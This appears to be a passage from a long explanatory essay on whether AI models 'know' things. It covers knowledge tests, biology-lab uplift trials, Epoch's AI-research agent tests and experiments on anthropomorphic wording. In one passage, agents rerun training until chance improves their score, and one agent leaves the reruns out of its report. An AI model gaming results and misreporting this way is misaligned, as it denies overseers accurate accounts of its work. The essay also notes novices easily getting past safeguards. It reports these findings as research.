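| It will answer a paraphrase | "Name the city that serves as the French capital." | The answer depends on one form of words |
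| It will answer the reversed question | "Paris is the capital of which country?" | The association works in only one direction |
| It will draw inferences | "Is the capital of France north or south of Lyon?" | It can't combine this fact with others, or lacks one of the others |
| It will use the fact in a plan | "Book me a train from Lyon to the French capital." | It can recall the fact when asked for it, but doesn't apply it |

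The main argument for keeping the word "knows" is that it lets a writer make many predictions at once about questions and tasks that nobody has tried. The conditional analysis of ability in the previous section requires a system's success at a task to be more than a coincidence. A knowledge claim adds that successes at different tasks come from the same source. Ryle's traveller with the memorised table fails on inference, and Budding's common mechanism would explain why a system passes several of the tests together.

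Each test also provides evidence that the direct question can't. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the model has a usable grasp of a fact and that it has merely memorised one sentence. The model would answer the direct question correctly either way. If a model with a usable grasp would answer the reversed question correctly 90% of the time, and one with only the sentence 20% of the time, a correct answer raises the chance of a usable grasp from 50% to about 82%. If the corresponding figures for an inference are 80% and 10%, a correct inference raises the chance further, to about 97%, provided the two tests are independent.

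Paris is almost too easy an example, because France and Paris appear together so often that a model could pass several of these tests by linking each country to its best-known city. Such a model would name Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia. An assessor who wants to know whether a model distinguishes capitals from famous cities should therefore include countries whose capital is not their best-known city.

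Tests that rely on inference also need care, because a model can have the fact being tested and still answer wrongly. A model that puts the French capital south of Lyon may have the wrong location for Lyon. A model that infers from "Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands" that foreign embassies must be there has the right capital but wrongly assumes that embassies are always in capitals. Most are in The Hague.

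One objection to keeping the word "knows" is that predictions based on it often fail. GPT-4 correctly answered the question about the ball and the box, then failed when the question was only reworded. If such failures are common, "knows" overstates what models can do, and it would be safer to report only the questions they answered.

A failed prediction, however, shows that a particular knowledge claim was false or too broad, not that such claims are useless. We do the same with people, and withdraw the claim that a student knows the date of a battle if she can't say whether it came before or after the war ended. "The model answers this question correctly" is safer only because it predicts so little, and a hospital that buys an AI system wants to know how it will answer questions from nurses who have never seen the test.

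When a model fails often, the tester needs to record the results for each fact, because average scores don't show how many facts pass every test. Suppose a test covers 1,000 facts, and a model gets 950 right when asked directly, 900 in paraphrase, 700 in reverse and 600 in an inference. The number of facts that pass all four tests could be anywhere from 150, if no fact fails more than one test, to 600, if every fact that fails any test also fails the inference test.

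The objection is stronger when it concerns what listeners assume. Nearly everyone who can name the capital of France can also say which country Paris is the capital of, so a listener who hears "knows" takes the second ability for granted. If a model can answer the first question but not the second, the listener will be misled. Someone who has tried only the direct question should therefore report only that the model answers it. "Knows" is a fair summary once the model has also succeeded on most of a sample of paraphrases, reversals, inferences and plans.

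### Knowledge as one ingredient of ability

A system can pass all these tests and still contribute little to a practical task. One proposal divides what a task requires into knowledge, cognitive capabilities and physical capabilities. To repair a boiler, for example, a householder needs to know what the fault codes mean, work out which fault explains the symptoms, and replace the part. A chatbot can explain the codes and help with the diagnosis, but the householder has to replace the part.

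Suppose a householder has a 20% chance of having the right information, a 50% chance of making the right diagnosis with it, and a 40% chance of then carrying out the repair, for an overall chance of success of 4%. If a chatbot raises the chance of having the right information to 90%, the overall chance rises to 18%. If it also raises the chance of a right diagnosis to 80%, the overall chance reaches about 29%. The overall chance can't go above 40% unless the chatbot also makes the householder better at carrying out the repair, perhaps by giving advice on photographs of the work. An assessor of weapons risks can use the same division to ask which of an attacker's deficiencies a system makes up for.

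Ryle's chess example shows why it would be a mistake to fill this scheme's "cognitive" category with more information, such as instructions for choosing between fault codes. The householder would still have to apply the instructions. An evaluator should measure diagnosis by giving people faulty boilers, or at least realistic descriptions of them, and counting the correct diagnoses.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a different division, between stored knowledge and flexible reasoning. A chess player may play the first ten moves from memory and then have to work out the next. Stored knowledge and reasoning can partly replace each other, whereas in the boiler example no amount of information can replace a missing pair of hands. Remembering a formula saves an engineer from having to derive it, and an engineer who has forgotten it may be able to work it out.

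The same score can come from very different mixtures of memorising answers and working them out. Suppose one system has memorised the answers to 60% of a company's test questions and can work out half of the rest. Another has memorised only 20% but can work out three quarters of the rest. Both score 80%. If the company replaces all the questions with ones whose answers neither system has memorised, the first system's score falls to 50% and the second's only to 75%.

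The mixture also affects how well some safety measures work. A developer might leave dangerous facts out of a model's training data so that the model can't supply them. This works best against a system that relies on recall. A system that reasons well may be able to derive some of the missing facts, or find them if it has web access. If it can save its results, it won't have to work them out again.

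## How far do test results for knowledge predict what gets done?

Somebody usually has to act on a model's answer, whether the model remembered it or derived it. The clearest evidence on how much of the model's knowledge is lost in that step comes from biology, where researchers have tested models on written questions and then tested people using the models in a laboratory.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems and so comes closer to measuring know-how than most written exams do.

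However, the 94% is o3's percentile rank among experts, not the share of questions it answered correctly. The questions are hard to get right because the test-taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. In a later study, experts averaged only 22%, so a model could outscore nearly all of them and still get most of the questions wrong.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether models like o3 help beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many already knew some biology.

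The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

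There were five tasks. Three of them were "core" tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants worked with a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
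| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which Active Site had chosen in advance. Five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. With so few successes, the trial can't show whether AI reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

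The results look better for AI on smaller steps. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded than of the other group. Chance would almost never produce such a one-sided result if the steps were independent, but they come in sequence. Anyone who gets past an early step can also count towards the group's total at later ones, so a few able participants could put their group ahead on nearly every step. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

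While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters to predict its main result, and few expected one this low. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists in the sample were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. They mainly overestimated how many beginners would finish. They expected AI to increase the completion rate by about a third, which is close to what Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. The superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) came much closer on the completion rates, at 8% and 16%, but expected AI to double the rate.

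### Novices at a computer

A study published in the same month as the Active Site trial found much more uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing them up to 13 hours for the longest. Some were examination questions and others required programming. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

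That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself slightly more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5% without AI and 28% with it, above the experts' 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI.

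The models probably account for much of the novices' performance. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to several models scored only 25%. Even before any lab work, the novices had lost about half of the performance available to them. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

On one benchmark, a long virology design problem, AI didn't help novices, who scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. The result is harder to interpret because an instruction was accidentally left out of the task and the models refused some requests, but the explanation is plausible.

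### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran before either of these studies. The scientists asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

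Three of the five people with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had finished. A chemical test then confirmed that three people with AI and two without had made the right product.

These numbers are far too small to establish an effect. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded at the first attempt in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have reached statistical significance, and think studies like theirs should focus on how people use AI and where they go wrong.

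Their observations are more useful than their totals. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but some people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. A written test would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

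### Why the results are compatible

The results of the laboratory trial and the computer study are closer than the headline figures suggest. Without AI, 6.6% of Active Site's participants completed the core tasks. If AI had multiplied their odds by 4.16, Zhang and colleagues' best estimate, about 23% of the AI group would have finished, which is above the trial's upper confidence limit of roughly 17%. If AI had multiplied the odds by 2.63, the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval, about 16% would have finished, which is within the trial's confidence interval. The best estimates are still far apart, so the difference between the tasks probably matters too.

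When a task is done at a computer, the model's answer is the finished work, so a novice can get full marks by copying it without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice has to turn the answer into a long series of actions, notice when something looks wrong, and describe the problem well enough to get a useful reply. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, accordingly suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also points out that novices lack experimental skill as well as information.

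In the Active Site trial, however, AI's biggest advantage was in a hands-on task, keeping cells alive. Specialists had expected this task to depend on skills people learn from a mentor, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. It did slightly worse on only one task, assembling DNA, which involves a lot of analysis that people can do at a desk.

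The participants' chat records help explain this. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for looking after cells, but they often got the DNA analysis wrong and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. An expert would have caught some of these mistakes, but a beginner had little reason to doubt a confident answer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a correct movement looks like.

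As in the boiler repair example, success at single tasks needn't show up in the main result. Active Site notes that the chance of completing all the core tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one, but this holds only if success at one task is unrelated to success at another. Participants couldn't attempt the virus task until they had succeeded with cells, so the people who completed all three were those who succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production. Multiplying those two rates predicts that about two people in each group would complete all three tasks, but four did in one group and five in the other. The same few people were probably good at everything, and with so few of them, the result depended heavily on which group they happened to join.

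### Objections to the trial

The trial mostly used models that are now old. It began with o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, and GPT-5 arrived only near the end. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, counted four new leading models released while it was under way. Earlier results suggest that the age of the models matters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, even on tasks done entirely on paper. Novices using 2025 models did far better on paper than people with only the internet. Results in laboratories could improve in the same way a few years later.

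No comparable laboratory trial with newer models seems to have appeared. In work published by OpenAI, GPT-5 suggested changes that considerably improved a standard laboratory method when human scientists carried them out. This shows that a newer model can be useful to skilled people, but it doesn't measure uplift, because the work compared a new method with an old one. OpenAI has also worked with Ginkgo Bioworks to connect a model to a robotic laboratory, where it designed experiments and revised them based on the results, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Robots would remove the need for manual skill, but only for people with access to such a laboratory, and its owners could refuse suspicious work.

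After learning the trial's result, the forecasters didn't expect a repeat to turn out very differently. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Their earlier forecasts were far off, so these deserve only modest confidence.

Critics also argue that novices are the wrong people to test. Someone with laboratory training can recognise bad advice and ask better questions, so they may get more out of the same model. Even an equal proportional gain matters more for people who start with a better chance of success. If AI makes success 1.5 times as likely, a novice's chance might rise by 3 percentage points, from 6% to 9%, while a trained biologist's might rise by 15, from 30% to 45%. However, there are far more novices. The criticism doesn't undermine the trial's findings about novices,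 but it does mean that a reassuring result can't be extended to experts. METR makes a similar point and warns that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

The most serious problem is that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Active Site had planned for about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. Only 6.6% finished without AI, and at that rate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. Detecting that reliably would take more than 600 people, about four times as many as took part. In the Los Alamos pilot, by contrast, most people without AI eventually finished, which left little room for improvement. A good task for such a trial is one that some people in the control group can complete and many can't,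 and it is hard to find one without first testing it on people.

Participants may also have used AI badly. Two in five of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed with cells. This is weak evidence about whether more use would have helped, because nobody assigned the amount of use at random and people who are struggling tend to ask more questions.

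Other features of the trial could have made AI look more useful than it would be to a real attacker. For example, the models had no safety filters, whereas public versions might refuse to help. Such refusals may not be much of an obstacle, since about 90% of the novices with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. METR concludes that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the world.

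### The same gap in AI research

A model's knowledge can also be a poor guide to what it gets done when the whole job takes place on a computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialised chips. Neither model had seen the published paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

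The first result concerns invention, while the next is closer to the question of knowledge. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. The older Fable 5 also fell short, even though Epoch gave it the full text of the paper. Astra might well have scored highly on a test that only asked it to explain the method.

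Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them. Their evidence covers a single method, and human engineers also often fail to reproduce a result from the published paper alone. Still, the evidence rules out people's clumsiness with equipment as the only reason knowledge fails to turn into achievement in the biology results.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a paper from July 2026, describes agents that had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Together, the two studies suggest that a project can fail for lack of good ideas or good execution, and that a test of the model's knowledge wouldn't show which to expect.

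Agents can also make their achievements look better than they are. In Epoch's test, Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Sol didn't mention the repeats in its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Finding out what an agent has done therefore requires checking its work as well as reading its report.

High scores on many benchmarks don't guarantee good work either. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, as Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

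### What a knowledge score can support

A low score on a good test of dangerous knowledge is more informative than a high one. If a model can't answer experts' troubleshooting questions, it probably can't guide a beginner through the same problems. As METR points out, developers used to rely on this reasoning to help rule out risks. It stopped working when models overtook the experts. Even a low score isn't conclusive, because people can sometimes get more out of models than a simple test does. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored 28% on one very difficult general exam, while the best model alone scored 21%.

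A high score supports the claim that the model can supply that kind of information to somebody who asks for it well, so an assessor can no longer argue that attackers would fail for lack of it. But the score doesn't show how much the model raises anybody's chance of success. It would be a mistake to assume a large increase after the Active Site trial, but the trial could easily have missed an increase, so it doesn't prove that there is none.

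Even when a trial measures an increase in laboratory success, harm may not increase as much. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once they knew the trial's result. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters raised their median only to 0.7%. These are opinions about a rare event, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

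Better tests could narrow the gap between scores and outcomes. Liu, Ho and colleagues argue in *LifeSciBench* that most biology benchmarks consist of narrow questions that test only knowledge, and they offer 750 tasks meant to resemble real research. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large laboratory studies to find exactly where AI helps people, then using those findings to build tests that researchers can repeat cheaply on each new model. METR would like such trials about twice a year, to check whether benchmark scores still predict anything useful. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of some leading benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. METR thinks finding staff to run trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

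Developers must make decisions before those results arrive, often within weeks of finishing a model. METR advises them to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to develop. It also argues that waiting for a trial is tolerable only if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, so a company that plans to publish a model's parameters has much less room to delay its response to a high knowledge score.

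## Does the choice of words change what people think of AI?

Most people who make decisions about AI read about it in news stories, product pages and briefing notes, and never see a laboratory trial or a test score. One source may say that a model "knows chemistry", while another describes the same model as software that produces text about chemistry. The first wording is anthropomorphic, meaning it attributes human characteristics to a system, and critics think such language misleads readers. Experiments have so far found that it has little immediate effect on most opinions about AI, but they have not tested some of the critics' main claims.

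### The case against human terms

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that describing AI systems in human terms hides their limits. They object to verbs of thought ("understand"), verbs of communication ("told", "lied") and sentences that present the system as the actor ("ChatGPT helps the students"). In their view, such wording oversells products, encourages people to rely on them too much, and draws attention away from the companies responsible for bad output.

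The objection dates from 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", the hopeful names that programmers give to parts of their programs. If a researcher calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, the name is no evidence of understanding, because the loop would run the same way under any other name. But the name may mislead people, especially the researcher. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it does part of what understanding involves. According to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later used his phrase for a common fallacy in thinking about AI.

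McDermott's test also works on sentences. If "the model knows organic chemistry" becomes "the model G0034s organic chemistry", the reader has to ask what evidence supports the claim, instead of treating the word "knows" as evidence. There may be plenty of evidence, since a model can pass the tests of paraphrase and inference that make "knows" a fair summary.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the criticism to law. Saying in a statute that AI "makes" a decision blurs the difference between a system producing an output and a person or institution deciding to act on it. Brookings also argues that human verbs give regulators nothing to test. For example, a contract for a system that can "see an apple" is less useful than one that defines the image conditions, the required performance and the tolerance for error.

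This argument about contracts doesn't depend on what people believe, so no survey could refute it. But the verb seems to matter less than whether the contract says how well the software must perform. Without an error rate, a contract for software that "detects apples" is as hard to enforce as one for software that "sees" them. If the contract requires the software to "see" 99% of apples in daylight at two metres, compliance is easy to test, even if the verb sounds odd.

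The computer scientist John McCarthy defended human terms in 1983, writing that they are justified when nothing else would be as convenient. Jessica discusses his argument in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Jessica accepts it but, like Shanahan, worries that people will start taking such terms literally. A suicidal person who assumes that a chatbot fully understands their situation could come to harm.

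### How common is the wording?

SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026) describes a search for mental verbs in more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries. Researchers at Iowa State University and two other universities looked for verbs such as "learns", "means" and "knows" next to "AI" or "ChatGPT". The most common pairings for each term were "AI needs", with 661 instances, and "ChatGPT knows", with only 32.

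Many of the 661 weren't anthropomorphic either. "AI needs large amounts of data" is like "the car needs gas", and "AI needs to be trained" describes work that people have to do. Other sentences, such as "AI needs to understand the real world", came closer to treating AI as a person. The researchers concluded that anthropomorphic wording is a matter of degree and is much rarer in news than they had expected. They suggested that Associated Press guidance, which discourages attributing human emotions to AI, may be part of the reason it is rare.

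The counts are hard to interpret because most news has nothing to do with AI. The share of sentences about ChatGPT that contain a mental verb would be a better measure. A search for two names also misses phrases such as "the chatbot knows" and "the model thinks". News may also be more restrained than AI companies' descriptions of their models' abilities.

Software could in principle count anthropomorphic sentences in any kind of text. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer*, trained a system to find them in scientific writing, but its F1 score was only 0.564, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are anthropomorphic with the share of anthropomorphic sentences that the system flags. If the two shares were equal, the system would miss 44% of anthropomorphic sentences, and 44% of the sentences it flagged would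 not be anthropomorphic.

### Trust in products

*From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how descriptions affect trust. In it, 954 people saw short descriptions of eight pairs of invented products, such as two tutoring apps or two drones. In each pair, one product was randomly selected to be described in human terms and the other in plain terms. Participants chose the product they would trust more or the one they thought would give users better output.

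When asked which product they would personally trust more, people chose the one described in human terms 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times. That is 51%, which is consistent with chance. The results were almost the same when people were asked which product would produce better output.

The kind of product seems to have affected personal trust more than the kind of verb. In the first study by Inie and colleagues, 56.5% of choices on personal trust favoured products described with verbs of thought, such as "know", "believe" and "decide". These products were all recommendation systems and personal assistants. The second study used verbs of thought for tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the share fell to 49.8%. It described the recommendation systems and assistants with verbs of action, such as "monitor" and "choose", and about 55% of choices still favoured the humanlike description.

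The forced choice doesn't measure how much people trusted either product. Some participants wrote that they distrusted both and had picked the one that would do less damage if it failed.

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them about driving software in three scenarios. The label made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the AI, how accountable they held it or how confident they would feel using it. But people who had read about trustworthy AI were more likely to agree that such systems "care about our well-being" and that learning to use them would be easy.

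Dorsch and Deroy tested eight attitudes of this kind, so a few could have differed by chance. After a standard correction for eight tests, the result about well-being would remain significant (p = 0.003), but the one about ease of use wouldn't (p = 0.048). Even the well-being result may have little to do with the label. The guidelines said that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so participants may have repeated what they had read.

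Nouns may matter more than verbs or adjectives. In two studies with 397 and 622 people, König, Grgić-Hlača and their co-authors found that the term used for a decision-making system, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or "computer program", affected how much people trusted it and how complex they thought it was.

### A broader test of opinions

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, examined more than trust. Between January and May 2026, they surveyed Americans with no background in computer science, gave them seven or eight pages of articles to read, and surveyed them again. They excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people.

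Hou and colleagues had some participants read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. For each technology, they prepared two versions of the same articles. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, to check whether a single reading could change anyone's views.

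The surveys produced 13 outcomes. Three measured how much responsibility people assigned to the user, the developer and the AI when something went wrong. Seven concerned whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other people, and the rest concerned loss of human control, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The table gives the average change after reading for three of them, in steps on a five-step scale:

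| Articles | AI's effect on society (higher is better) | Confidence in safety testing | Concern about losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human terms | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain terms | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human terms | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain terms | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

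Hou and colleagues measured the effect of wording by subtracting the average change among people who read plain terms from the average change among those who read human terms. The difference is only about 0.03 of a step for each of these three outcomes, and its direction for safety testing is opposite to the other two.

An ordinary significance test can't do much with such a result. It can give grounds to reject "no effect", but when it fails to do so, the reason may be that there is no effect or that there were too few participants. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

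$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{some effect})}$$

To calculate the denominator of the Bayes factor, they had to specify how large "some effect" might be. For questions with a five-step scale, they assumed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a step. By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is moderate evidence for "no effect", one below 1/3 is moderate evidence for an effect, and anything between is inconclusive.

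For AI's effect on society, the Bayes factor was 8.2, so the data were about eight times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one. Someone who initially thought an effect was as likely as not should now be 89% confident that there was none, and someone who was 90% sure that wording mattered should now be about 52% sure.

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years. The count slightly overstates the result, because one outcome is an average of six others. The evidence was weaker for each technology alone, favouring no effect on 7 outcomes for language models and 10 for recommendation systems.

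By contrast, there was strong evidence that the articles on danger changed some views. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as likely if the articles had changed people's views as if they hadn't, and the data on safety testing were 37 times as likely. The other 11 outcomes showed no change or were inconclusive. This makes the check less reassuring, because a few altered verbs are unlikely to change an opinion that a direct warning didn't detectably change.

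Loss of control was among the inconclusive outcomes, even though articles had warned about it. This is probably because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The later questions contained bolder claims, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI, so agreement fell in every group. Agreement fell by 0.14 among people who had read about dangers and by an average of 0.53 in the other four groups, which suggests that the warning raised concern. It also fell much less among people who had read about language models than among those who had read about recommendation systems, whichever terms the articles used. Both patterns fit Hou and colleagues' conclusion that readers respond more to the substance of a text than to its style.

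### Who gets the blame

The critics also say that human terms protect companies from blame. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, wording had no apparent effect on how people ranked the responsibility of users, developers and AI. But the wording varied in articles that explained the technology, while the cases of harm came later in the survey and were worded the same for everyone. The wording used to describe the harm itself might have more influence.

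Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested this with a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital. One version said that Dr. A.I. "tried" to give good advice based on "what it knew" and then "made an error". The other described the chatbot as something the company had designed, using the company's data. The 122 students who took part rated responsibility from 1 to 100.

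The averages hardly differed. Students gave the AI 50 points after reading the human version and 49 after the other, while the company got 72 and 69, respectively. Petersen and Almor then used a statistical model that let the effect of wording depend on each student's experience with AI. It indicated that students with little experience blamed the AI more after reading the human version, and that this version reduced the company's share of responsibility. The second finding is hard to accept without a larger study, because the company's average rating was slightly higher after the human version.

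An earlier experiment found clearer effects. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500 after announcing that an artificial intelligence had created it. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, told people a similar story, describing the AI either as an artist or as a tool that a human artist used. People told that the AI was an artist assigned more responsibility to it and to the technologist who had developed the algorithm, and less to the human artist. They also gave the technologist a larger share of the award or fine.

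This finding only partly supports the critics. Describing AI in human terms changed how people divided the blame, but they blamed the person who built the technology more and the person using it less. In another setting, that user might be a doctor or an official.

### How far do the results reach?

Participants in the 2026 experiment had heard about AI for years, and about 89% had used a chatbot, but they read for less than an hour. If human terms had already shaped their views, a few more pages in either human or plain terms might not change them. An experiment that controlled what people read for several months would be a better test, but much harder to run.

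Small effects might also add up. If each reading moved opinions by 0.03 of a step and the changes accumulated in full, 13 readings would equal the 0.40 drop that the articles on danger produced. But the effects could just as easily fade within a day, and the data can't distinguish 0.03 from zero, since the published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 0.1 of a step for the question about society. When Hou and colleagues repeated their calculations for language models assuming that any effect would be half as large, at least four of the seven outcomes that had favoured no effect became inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect but provides little evidence about a very small one.

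None of these studies tested judges, legislators or people who buy software for hospitals. They may be harder to sway, because a judge hears both sides and a careful buyer can ask to try the software first. But one mistake by any of them can affect thousands of others. The studies also did not test McDermott's original worry, which was mainly that researchers would mislead themselves. Hou and colleagues deliberately excluded anyone with a computer science degree or a course in AI.

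### "Knows" against "can do"

The experiments don't show whether "the model knows chemistry" misleads people more than "the model can plan a synthesis". Hou and colleagues counted wording as anthropomorphic if it used a verb strongly associated with people or made the AI the one acting. They changed sentences of the form "the model performs a task" to "the model is used to perform a task". Both "knows" and "can do" could therefore count as anthropomorphic in their comparison. Shardlow and colleagues similarly found that people tended to label sentences containing "can" as anthropomorphic.

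Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, came closer to testing ability claims by themselves. They showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant that displayed either one function or three. People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more kinds of things, but the display had no reliable direct effect on trust or any other outcome. This is mildly reassuring about long lists of capabilities, although the study tested the number of functions displayed, not the choice of verb.

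Researchers could test the effect of wording directly by giving people different descriptions of the same model and asking them to predict its results. One group might read that the model "knows organic chemistry", another that it "can plan chemical syntheses", and a third that its plans worked for 4 of 10 named compounds. Everyone would then estimate how many of ten new plans would work, and the researchers would try the plans. If 4 worked, and the first group had guessed 8 while the second had guessed 5, "knows" would be the more misleading verb. If the first two groups had both guessed 8 and only the third came close, the problem would be the missing success rate, and changing the verb wouldn't fix it.

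Such predictions have right answers, unlike opinions about AI's effect on society. They would therefore test Bender and Inie's central claim, that human terms hide what a system can't do, more directly than any of these experiments has.

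## How should a capability claim be worded?

A 2023 proposal recommends that people who discuss catastrophic risks from AI say "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence", on the grounds that "intelligence" starts arguments that have little to do with danger. Some listeners take the word to imply consciousness and others object that nobody has defined it, so the conversation never gets to what the system might do. People could lose control of a system that plans ahead and manipulates them whether or not it really understands anything. The proposal applies only to discussions of risk, since researchers who study machine understanding still need the word "intelligence".

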